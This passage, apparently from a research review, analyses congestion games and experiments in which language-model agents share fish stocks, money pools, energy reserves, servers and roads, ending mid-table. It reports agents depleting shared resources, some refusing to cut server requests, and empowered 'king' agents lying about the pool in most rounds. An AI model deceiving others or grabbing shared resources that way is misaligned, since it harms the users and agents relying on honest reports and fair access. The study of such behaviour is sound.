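The loss can be larger with a few agents that each add a noticeable amount of congestion. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the ratio in this case is at most 5/2 for linear delays. Three agents and six servers are enough to reach it. In this example, the delay on each server equals its number of users, and each agent can choose a short set of servers or a long one.

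| Agent | Short set | Long set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1, G1 | H2, H3, G2 |
| 2 | H2, G2 | H3, H1, G3 |
| 3 | H3, G3 | H1, H2, G1 |

If all three agents choose their short sets, no server has more than one user, and each agent waits 2 minutes. If all three choose their long sets, every H server has two users and every G server has one, so each agent waits 5 minutes. An agent that switched to its short set would then share its H server with two others and its G server with one, for a wait of 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. No agent gains by switching alone, so this worse outcome is an equilibrium.

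The good outcome is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to its long set would wait 6 minutes instead of 2. The price of anarchy describes only the worst equilibrium, so a ratio of 5/2 doesn't predict that agents will do that badly. In this example, the equilibrium they reach depends on where they start.

The bounds also depend on how steeply delays rise. In Pigou's example, suppose the second route takes 60 minutes multiplied by the eighth power of the share of users on it. It takes about 6 minutes when three quarters of the users choose it, but still 60 when all of them do. They all choose it anyway, and the ratio rises to about 3.1.

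| Who chooses | Worst ratio, linear delays | Worst ratio, delays rising with the eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| very many tiny users | 4/3 | about 3.1 |
| a few users who can each split their traffic | at most 3/2 | 512 |
| a few users who must each pick one set | 5/2 | more than 800,000 |

The largest figures come from games built to make the loss as large as possible, so they are a poor guide to the loss on a typical server. But they do show that no general bound applies to systems whose delay grows very quickly near their capacity limit.

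### Getting stuck in a bad equilibrium

Some services turn users away when they are full instead of slowing down as they fill up. Altarelli, Braunstein and Dall'Asta (2014) studied this case in *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems*. In their model, each user gets a certain value from each service unit, puts a certain load on it and can join only if there is room.

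In their small example, unit a can carry a load of 3 and unit b a load of 4.

| User | Value of a | Value of b | Load on a | Load on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If user 1 gets into a first, it fills the unit, and the other two have to use b. Both units are then full, and the users get a total value of 3. (The paper gives 2, but its own values add up to 3.) User 2 would gain 3 by moving to a but can't get in. If user 2 uses a while the others use b, the total value is 5, even though neither unit is full. Both outcomes are equilibria, so capacity can be fully used without going to the users who value it most.

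The potential in this game equals the total value. A user that moves into free space harms nobody, so every selfish move raises the total, unlike the move from B to A in the four-agent example. The loss comes only from users blocking each other.

Altarelli and colleagues found that in larger versions, the number of equilibria grows exponentially and most of them have a low total value. Users who took turns choosing their best responses still usually reached a good equilibrium, but they could end up in a bad one if the units were close to full at the start. An operator may therefore get a better result by gradually letting agents onto an empty system than by restarting a full system with everyone in place.

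### Servers with queues

On a real server, random arrivals can cause waiting even when there is enough capacity on average. The simplest model of this has one queue, jobs that arrive at random and processing times that vary at random. If the server can process μ jobs a minute and receives λ, a job takes on average

1/(μ − λ)

minutes, including the wait. A server that can process 10 jobs a minute takes 0.2 minutes per job when it receives 5 a minute, 1 minute when it receives 9, and 10 minutes when it receives 9.9. No straight line or fixed power describes this, so none of the bounds in the table apply.

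*On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) analyses several such servers of different speeds. Each user has a fixed stream of jobs and divides it among the servers to minimise the average time its own jobs take. The total time for all users' jobs is lowest when a central dispatcher assigns them.

The user and the dispatcher see the cost of an extra job differently. If a user already sends z jobs a minute to a server, one more costs it

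1/(μ − λ) + z/(μ − λ)²

The first term is the time the new job takes, and the second is the delay it adds to the user's other jobs. The dispatcher's formula is the same, except that λ, the server's total load, replaces z. With n equal users, each user therefore counts only 1/n of the extra delay, which is another case of dilution.

As a result, selfish users send too much work to the fast servers. Kishor and Niyogi prove that, for any k, the users together send at least as much load to the k fastest servers as the dispatcher would. The users may also leave idle some slow servers that the dispatcher would use, but they never use a server that the dispatcher would leave idle.

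The reason is easiest to see with very many small users. They spread out until all the servers in use take equally long, so each has the same spare capacity, μ − λ. The dispatcher, by contrast, gives each server spare capacity in proportion to the square root of its speed. A fast server handles more jobs, so a delay there affects more of them, and the dispatcher therefore leaves it more spare capacity.

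In the paper's numerical examples, the loss is tiny. Two users each send 4 jobs a minute to two servers that can process 8.5 and 0.6 jobs a minute. Together they send about 7.66 jobs a minute to the fast server, while the dispatcher would send 7.63, so their jobs take 0.3% longer. When each user sends 3.25 jobs a minute instead, neither uses the slow server, and the loss is 0.4%.

These examples have only two users, so each still bears half the extra delay it causes. With more users, Kishor and Niyogi's formulas give much larger losses for the same servers and the same 8 jobs a minute.

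| Equal users | Load on the fast server | Load on the slow server | Average minutes per job | Loss compared with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| central dispatcher | 7.63 | 0.37 | 1.30 | – |
| 2 | 7.66 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7.77 | 0.23 | 1.41 | 9% |
| 100 | 7.92 | 0.08 | 1.71 | 32% |
| very many | 7.95 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 40% |

Splitting the same work among more independent agents is enough to turn a negligible loss into a serious one. If two operators each coordinate fifty of the hundred agents, the loss falls back to 0.3%.

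Kishor and Niyogi also prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when the numbers of users and servers can both grow. Their proof uses one fast server that can process 1 job a minute and m − 1 slow servers that can each process 1/m² jobs a minute. The users' work leaves the servers with a combined spare capacity of only 1/(2m) jobs a minute. With very many users, the price of anarchy is about 3.3 for ten servers and about 29 for a hundred.

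With ten servers, the system runs at about 95% of its total capacity. The users load the fast server to 99.5% and leave the slow ones half empty, while the dispatcher would run the fast server at 97.4% and the slow ones at 74%. The difference of about two percentage points on the fast server accounts for most of the loss, because delay rises steeply near the limit.

Earlier research had already found that the ratio can grow without limit for tiny users when resources have fixed capacities. It is bounded if every server could carry all the traffic alone. If the total traffic is R and the slowest server can process u, the ratio is then at most

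½·(1 + √(u/(u − R)))

That gives about 1.2 if the traffic is half of what the slowest server can process, 2.1 if it is 90%, and 5.5 if it is 99%. Spare capacity therefore limits the loss even when nobody coordinates the users.

Kishor and Niyogi use "tragedy of the commons" to describe a different problem from Hardin's. They show how selfish agents distribute work badly among servers. The number of jobs is fixed, so no user can take more than its share, and the model can't show whether selfish agents would create too much work. The model also requires every server to receive less work than it can process, so the servers the paper calls "overloaded" are busier than they should be but never over capacity.

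### A penalty on fast servers

To correct the imbalance, Kishor and Niyogi propose a penalty that makes fast servers look slower to the users. Each user multiplies the time its jobs take on a server by

1 + β·μ/μ_min

where μ_min is the speed of the slowest server and β sets the strength of the penalty. Users still choose for themselves, as they would with a toll, and the servers run at the same speed as before.

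When users are of equal size, the penalty always moves work from faster to slower servers, but it doesn't always reduce the total delay, because a strong penalty moves too much. Kishor and Niyogi prove an improvement only for the case where the new loads lie on a straight line between the old equilibrium and the dispatcher's plan. They don't say how to choose β, and they don't show that the scheme works for users of different sizes.

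Their example with two users shows how narrow the useful range of β can be. The users match the dispatcher's plan if β is about 0.02, but above roughly 0.05 they do worse than without any penalty. With β = 1, their jobs take about 21% longer than with no penalty, while the loss that the penalty was meant to correct was only 0.3%.

The right strength also depends on how many users decide independently. With very many small users on the same two servers, β would have to be about 0.27, more than thirteen times as high. An operator who counts accounts instead of independent decision-makers would therefore make the penalty far too strong.

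## Experiments in which AI agents decide how much to take

Experiments can show whether language-model agents overuse a shared resource, but it's harder to show that they do so because each bears only a small share of the harm. An agent may also overuse the resource because it miscalculates, misreads the rules or follows a prompt that tells it to be selfish.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation on which Hammond and colleagues based their evidence of depletion. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the agents can talk. If fewer than 5 tons of fish remain, the lake collapses permanently. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts up to 12 months.

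Two other tasks use the same mathematics. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a river they pollute. An agent's score is the amount it takes. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging greed or restraint.

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake always refills and each ends the year with 120 tons, but few groups came close to this. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each of three tasks.

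| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average amount taken per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

The commons model predicts that short-sighted agents will cause a collapse in the first month. Once the group has caught 50 tons, an agent that catches another ton gains 1 ton. If the agent left it in the lake, it would become 2 tons, and the agent could expect to get a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons.

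Selfish agents that looked further ahead could sustain the lake, though. Catches are public, so the others can retaliate. If the other four catch 10 tons each, an agent that takes the remaining 60 in the first month destroys a lake from which it could have caught 120 over the year. So we can't infer from the lake's survival that the agents are unselfish, or from its collapse that they calculated their own advantage correctly.

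Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. Models that formed better beliefs about the other agents tended to have groups that survived longer (a correlation of 0.83). Groups also lasted significantly longer when agents had to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. However, the sentence that Piatti and colleagues added to the prompt for this also stated how much the agents could take before the stock would shrink. It may have helped because the agents no longer had to work out that limit themselves. This explanation fits poor foresight better than dilution, since knowing the limit doesn't change an agent's share of the harm.

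Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and 62% of what they said was negotiation. In a repeated game, talk without enforcement can help selfish agents settle on a limit that each then has reason to keep. It would make no difference to them if taking the maximum were a dominant strategy for the whole run.

Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a norm, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average amount taken per agent from 66 to 35. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

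### What newer models did

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing task. They confirmed that large models could sustain the lake with or without the added sentence, while small ones failed without it. Of the newer models they tested, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini usually exhausted the lake within the first months. In groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, the stronger DeepSeek-V3 agents led the GPT-4o-mini agents to behave more like them. These results rest on three runs per setting for the older models and five for the newer ones.

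In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) built a successor to GovSim with four agents, no conversation and a different payoff. The agents share a pool of $120, and each agent can take up to $30 in each of 12 rounds. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The agents know how many rounds remain.

In each round, an agent receives a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If it takes one more dollar, it gains about 33 cents and loses 25, while the other three agents lose a total of 75 cents. The dilution condition holds, but the agent's net gain is only about 8 cents.

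In this version, GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini all sustained the pool in every run. o4-mini was the only model that often failed, sustaining the pool in 40% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini had failed in the fishing task. The smaller reward for overuse or the $30 cap may have helped it here, but the two simulations differ in too many ways to tell.

Selfish agents could also behave this way, though it looks like cooperation. The pool refills, so the group can take $60 a round without lasting damage, and each agent gains by taking its $15. An agent that took $30 instead would immediately gain $1.25, but the pool would then refill to only $90. If the others carried on as before, the agent would lose more than $1.25 in the next round.

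The four Llama agents together earned exactly $920, the same total as in a selfish equilibrium where each agent takes $15 for eleven rounds and $30 in the last. They would have earned $1,440 if nobody had taken anything. Borah's efficiency measure still gives Llama a perfect score, because it rewards taking the full sustainable amount. GPT-4o, which took less, scored lower on efficiency but earned $1,052.

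### One agent with more power

Borah then gave one of the four agents more power. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first announces how much the pool contains and can lie about it. The payoff rule stays the same, so each agent still bears a quarter of the immediate loss.

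| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king | With a king who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Across all eleven models that Borah tested, survival fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. In the six models shown here, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it.

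Some kings took more than was in their own interest. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first round, out of the roughly $76 left after the other agents took theirs. This earned the king about $25 and ended the game. If the king had taken $15, it would have earned about $20 and the pool would have refilled. In the worst case, the other three would then have taken their maximum of $30 each, and the king could still have taken the last $30 and earned another $10, for a total of about $30.

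Borah's game copies an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) with human players, in which kings took $18.16 on average. The human groups played only one round, so a selfish king would have taken everything. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first round, close to the human average, but Llama's took $60. The models' kings had more reason to hold back than the human kings, because eleven more rounds followed.

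Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these results well. When Borah tested the models separately, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount on all 50 questions, and all six models chose the strategy with the higher long-run payoff at least 92% of the time. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain them either. When Borah replaced those words with neutral names for two models, GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs, while GPT-4o survived in all five.

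The small number of runs is a more serious problem. Borah set the models to always give their most likely output, so repeated runs can be nearly identical. Llama's total payoff with equal agents didn't vary at all between runs. Five such runs may be little better than one for predicting how the model would behave under slightly different conditions.

### An energy reserve compared with selfish play

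In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated what selfish agents would do and compared it with what language models did. In their simulation, four agents all run on the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3). Each agent needs 10 kWh of electricity at night but has only 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so it is 2.75 kWh short.

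The agents can request the missing energy from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. They can also contribute energy to it or cut their demand by up to 3 kWh. If the reserve runs short, each agent receives a share in proportion to its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. Heavy use also reduces its capacity.

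Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to keep its own supply going "for as long as the run lasts", without asking it to cooperate. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what others took, and they didn't know that a run would last 24 rounds. Each model played ten runs in each condition. In the main conditions, demand stayed the same while the speed of renewal varied.

Their main measure, the reserve gap, is how far the reserve is below half full, averaged over all rounds. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty.

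| Who decides | Demand at 80% of the highest renewal | 100% | 110% | 120% | 120%, with fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Selfish agents, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Selfish agents, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

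When demand was at 120% of the highest renewal and renewal was slow, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve. The agents could have avoided this if each had cut its use by less than 0.5 kWh a night at first, because their combined shortfall was only about 1.8 kWh a night. Once the reserve was empty, each agent was short by 2.75 kWh every night.

The last two rows come from a calculation in which each agent maximises only its own result, losing 1 point for each kilowatt-hour it takes from the grid and half a point for each one it switches off. At a discount factor of 0.95, these selfish agents would have kept the reserve at a healthy level in all five conditions, as would a single planner choosing for all four agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore conclude that self-interest alone didn't cause the depletion. The models behaved more like impatient selfish agents.

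This conclusion is weakened by the fact that the agents did not know how long the run would last. A discount factor includes the chance that there is no next round, so 0.90 also fits a perfectly patient agent that expects about ten rounds, and 0.95 fits one that expects about twenty. The agents could not know which was closer to the truth. The condition with fast renewal is better evidence of overuse, because there the models depleted the reserve far more than selfish agents would, even with a discount factor of 0.90.

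The prompt may explain part of that excess. It described the renewal as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which suggests that an emptier reserve renews faster, but below half full, an emptier reserve renews more slowly. Agents saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't see it falling. The selfish agents in the calculation optimised against the true renewal rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, partial understanding of renewal and failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

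The calculation is also limited to fixed rules, such as always requesting the same fraction of what is missing. It finds one approximate equilibrium, but doesn't rule out another in which selfish agents drain the reserve because they expect the others to do so.

At 120% with slow renewal, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10, but the other two models' gaps did not change significantly. Gemini's improvement suggests that at least some of its overuse was a mistake, because more careful reasoning about the same incentives wouldn't necessarily reduce the gap if impatience or dilution fully explained it.

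### Five agents and a server with 20 TFLOPS

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a server much like the one in the ten-agent example. Five agents produce images, text, video, code and speech. The server can supply 20 TFLOPS of computing power per round (a TFLOPS is a trillion calculations a second), and each agent requests between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to no more than 20, every agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to a larger total X, an agent that requested x gets only

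x·(20/X)²

Because of the square, overloading the server wastes capacity. If all five request 8 TFLOPS, the total is 40 and the server delivers only 10, half of its capacity.

| The other four each request | An agent that requests 4 gets | An agent that requests 8 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2 |

Requesting 8 is a dominant strategy for an agent that cares only about its own output. But each agent gets twice as much when all five request 4 as when all five request 8. Requests are free, so an agent has no reason to ask for less. It might ask for less if it had to bid for capacity.

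Huang and colleagues called this "competitive resource overreach" and tested three prompts. One told the agents to prioritize the quality of their own work over avoiding overload. Another reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After each of five rounds, the agents received a report on how much the server had allocated and how much it had cut.

Agents overloaded the server under all three prompts. It lost the most capacity under the prompt that told agents to put their own work first, and some agents kept refusing to reduce their requests. The larger loss fits the commons model well, because that prompt gave agents a selfish goal and the payoff rule made large requests profitable.

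Overload under the other prompts is harder to interpret, because an agent that puts avoiding overload first still has to guess what the others will request. It may ask for 6 because it wrongly expects two of them to ask for little. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt isn't enough and that hard limits may be necessary. Their three repetitions per prompt support the claim that overload is easy to produce, but provide little evidence of how often it would occur with other models or wording.

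### Does a smaller share of the harm lead to more overuse?

None of the experiments so far varied each agent's share while keeping the rest of the game the same. GovSim and the server had five agents, and Borah's game and the energy reserve had four. These experiments can show that agents overuse the resource when the dilution condition holds, but not that they would stop if it didn't.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. To make this affordable, they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs played 20 rounds without further calls to the model, given only the number of others that had cooperated in earlier rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total. Half of the prompts asked for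 selfish strategies, using that word or a similar one, and half asked for altruistic or otherwise group-minded ones.

The programs played three games:

- In the public-goods game, a player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among all n players, so a contributor gets back 2/n.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes either a small share of a renewable stock or twice as much. If all take the larger share in one round, the stock is gone.
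- In the threshold game, every player gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and a player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 point more.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their agents. Over 2,000 rounds, users tended to copy others who earned more. The researchers measured welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

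| Game | What an agent recovers of the point it contributes, or later loses of its extra catch | Welfare | Users with group-minded agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Common pool, groups of 4 | about 35% | 91% | 56% |
| Common pool, groups of 64 | under 2% | 15% | 19% |
| Threshold, groups of 4 | depends on the others | 57% | 18% |
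| Threshold, groups of 64 | depends on the others | 23% | 9% |

The values in the second column are calculated from the payoff rules. For the common pool, the calculation assumes that one agent takes the larger amount once, from a full stock, while all the others take the smaller amount. In both games where the share can be calculated, it falls sharply as the group grows, and welfare falls with it. This is the direction the dilution condition predicts.

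As in the experiments with students, the condition doesn't predict how much players cooperate. Selfish agents should never contribute in the public-goods game, whether the group has 4 members or 64. But the agents in the small groups made 65% of the possible contributions. This figure comes from their welfare score, which in this game equals the share of players who contribute.

Willis and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. A group of 4 is more likely than a group of 64 to contain, by chance, only group-minded agents. Such a group earns a lot, so other users copy its members. This effect and dilution both favour small groups, and the experiment can't separate them.

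The models wrote each strategy once, for a group of any size, and the same programs then played in small and large groups, so the models never chose how to respond to a particular group size. One typical Gemini strategy contributes at first and continues only if the number of other contributors was at least half the size of the group. That rule depends on what the other agents do, but not on how much of its own contribution the agent gets back.

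Results were less consistent for groups with a fixed mix of strategies. In the common-pool game, Gemini's agents did well in every group of 4, but in groups of 64 they reached only 50% welfare even when all were group-minded. In the threshold game, larger groups also did worse when most agents were selfish. In the public-goods game, Willis and colleagues report that welfare falls sharply as the proportion of group-minded agents shrinks. They report no comparable effect of group size, even though an agent's return from contributing falls from 50% in a group of 4 to less than 1% in a group of 256.

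The wording of the prompt had a large effect. In a separate test of the public-goods strategies, those written to be selfish contributed between 8% and 14% of the time, and the group-minded ones between 39% and 68%. A single word could also matter. In the common-pool game, for all three models, strategies written to be "collective" were more like the selfish ones than the altruistic, benevolent and prosocial ones. The results therefore depend heavily on what users ask their agents to do. The experiment assumes these requests at the start and then changes them through copying.

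All three models were also smaller, cheaper versions, and Willis and colleagues used a low reasoning setting to limit costs. Given Gemini's improvement in the energy experiment, stronger models, or the same models with more time to reason, might write different strategies.

A better test would vary group size separately from each agent's share of the return, as Isaac and colleagues did with students. In the public-goods game, experimenters could multiply contributions by 2 in groups of 4 and by 32 in groups of 64, so that a contributor gets back half a point for each point it gives in both. If contributions still collapsed in the large groups, a smaller return per contributor couldn't be the cause. Experimenters could also keep the group at 4 and multiply contributions by 5, so that a contributor gets back 1.25 points for each point it gives. An agent that still refused to contribute would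 be acting against its own interest.

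## Experiments in which AI agents choose whether and where to go

Taking too much from a shared stock may well be an agent's best response, but staying on a crowded server often isn't, because the agent could do better by moving to an emptier one. Every other agent on the crowded server has the same reason to move. Congestion games always have a stable split, and agents that move one at a time can find it, but in most experiments with language models all the agents decide at once.

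### The El Farol problem

The standard example is the El Farol bar problem. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They can't talk beforehand, and they know only how many came in earlier weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares proves wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet evening and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

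Random choice gives a benchmark. Suppose that, compared with staying home, a person gains as much from going to an uncrowded bar as they lose from going to a crowded one. They are then indifferent between going and staying home if the bar is equally likely to be crowded or not, which happens when each of the others goes with a probability of about 0.59. If everyone goes with that probability, nobody can gain by going more or less often, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Attendance averages 59, but the bar is overcrowded in a little under half of all weeks. There are also equilibria in which the same 59 people always go and the other 41 never do. Duncan Whitehead's *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* (2008) finds that people who learn from their own results eventually split into two such groups.

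Arthur simulated people who forecast attendance using simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person had a few of these rules, chosen at random, and used whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. Zambrano (2004) later showed mathematically why the results resemble those of people who randomise in equilibrium.

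The simulation worked because people had different rules. Arthur left open what would happen if they all had the same rules. Given the same attendance figures, they would all make the same forecast, and the bar would be either full or empty. Agents built on one language model and given the same information come close to this case.

Communication may help agents coordinate their attendance. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 language-model agents could exchange messages as they moved around near the bar. They formed groups, and attendance settled slightly above the comfortable limit.

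### Two roads and a warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads over 60 rounds. All of them ran on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. If n of the N agents use a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N

minutes. An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and no agent gains by leaving it. If every agent tossed a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

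Each agent saw the road it had taken and its travel time for each of the past five days. The researchers varied the message that all agents received each morning.

| Morning message | Average trip in minutes | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96 | nearly all changed roads every day |
| yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | about two thirds changed roads each day |
| a tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | stayed close to an even split |
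| the tip, plus a warning that many others might follow it | 95 | about 96% stayed on the same road |

The one-sentence warning added about 30 minutes to the average trip. Agents avoided the less crowded road because they expected others to fill it. Hardly anyone took it, so it was again the less crowded road the next day, and the agents received the same tip and warning. All ten groups stayed in this pattern, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds.

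A split of 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other isn't an equilibrium. A trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would cut its trip to 26.4 minutes. It would also save the 46 agents left behind 1.6 minutes each and add 1.6 minutes to each of the 3 trips on the other road. This differs from a tragedy of the commons, where the action that benefits an agent harms the group, because the agents didn't make a switch that would have helped both the agent switching and the group.

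The agents had some evidence that they were wrong, since their own trips were long every day. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times on both roads to the warning, the average travel time fell only to 86 minutes.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but it lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, compared with about 92 without reasoning. Agents using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road in every run and averaged over 90 minutes with the tip alone. More reasoning may therefore help one model but lead another to make the same mistake even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others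 might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road.

Average travel time was lowest when only some of the agents were warned. In groups of 20, it was 71 minutes when all agents received yesterday's figures, 95 when all received the tip and warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the other 15 received the figures. Agents that saw the figures chose the road that had been emptier the day before about 70% of the time, while warned agents almost never chose it, so the mixed group split almost evenly between the two roads.

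### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game online in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes whether they were given yesterday's figures or the tip and warning, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, so the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. GPT agents given the warning behaved much more alike, with 98 of 100 taking the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

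Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning.

| AI agents among 20 players | Average trip, all players | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 | – |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people learned to take it, choosing it 91% of the time in groups with 15 agents. Even perfect choices by the five people in those groups could have lowered the average travel time only slightly more. If all five people take the recommended road and all 15 agents take the other, the people need 40 minutes and the agents 80, for an average of 70.

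People apparently learned this from their travel times without knowing how many of the players were AI agents. They knew only that some were, and on average they guessed 63% when the true share was 25% and 69% when it was 75%.

The group average doesn't show who is worse off because of the agents' mistake. If clients bear the consequences of their agents' choices, those who delegate could end up with longer trips than those who decide for themselves. Ezaki and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. The comparison between people and agents is also imperfect because the all-human and all-agent groups played at different times and only the people received money for short trips.

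### A server that had recovered

In the road experiment, agents ignored capacity they could see. In other settings, agents may first have to discover that the capacity exists. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs a round. If a server received more jobs than it could process, it picked at random which to process.

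The status report was two rounds old, so it listed A as down until the end. An agent had to try A anyway, and the agents rarely did so unprompted. In one version of the test, agents running on GPT-6 Luna missed 61% of their deadlines. Adding 69 words to the instructions to explain that A might recover and would then stay up cut this to 7%. A reminder of similar length about how old the report was and how the servers accepted jobs cut it only to 52%. Knowing the report's age was not enough, because the agents needed to know that A's status could have changed since.

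To test what happens after a discovery, the researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left. A could process six and B two, so eight jobs could succeed if six or seven agents chose A and the rest chose B. The agents also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. In the main test, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in each of 24 groups, so each time A processed six jobs and B processed none.

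Each agent had drawn a sensible conclusion from the record, but the group wasn't in equilibrium. With all nine agents on A, each had a 6 in 9 chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching alone to B. The agents didn't initially know that only nine remained, but even when told, Haiku's agents all still chose A.

The nine agents would have done better by choosing independently at random. If each chose A with a probability of 0.81, both servers would offer the same chance of success, and the group would complete about 7.29 jobs on average. This is the equilibrium when all agents use the same probability. The best shared probability is about 0.74, which would raise the average to 7.40 jobs.

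None of the five models reached that level in the comparison. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to the smaller server, B, and completed 4.9. Seeing the record still helped Sol's agents greatly, as they had completed only 2.1 jobs without it.

Crowding wastes capacity when one server receives more jobs than it can finish in time while another has room. Haiku's agents lost nothing by all choosing A when only six jobs were left, or when they had a second round in which to finish.

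### Different numbers for identical agents

The nine agents had received the same prompt, so nothing in it could lead one to choose A and another B. Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, while in another each received a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers equally often across the 24 groups.

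| Model | Jobs completed without a number | With the same number for all nine | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
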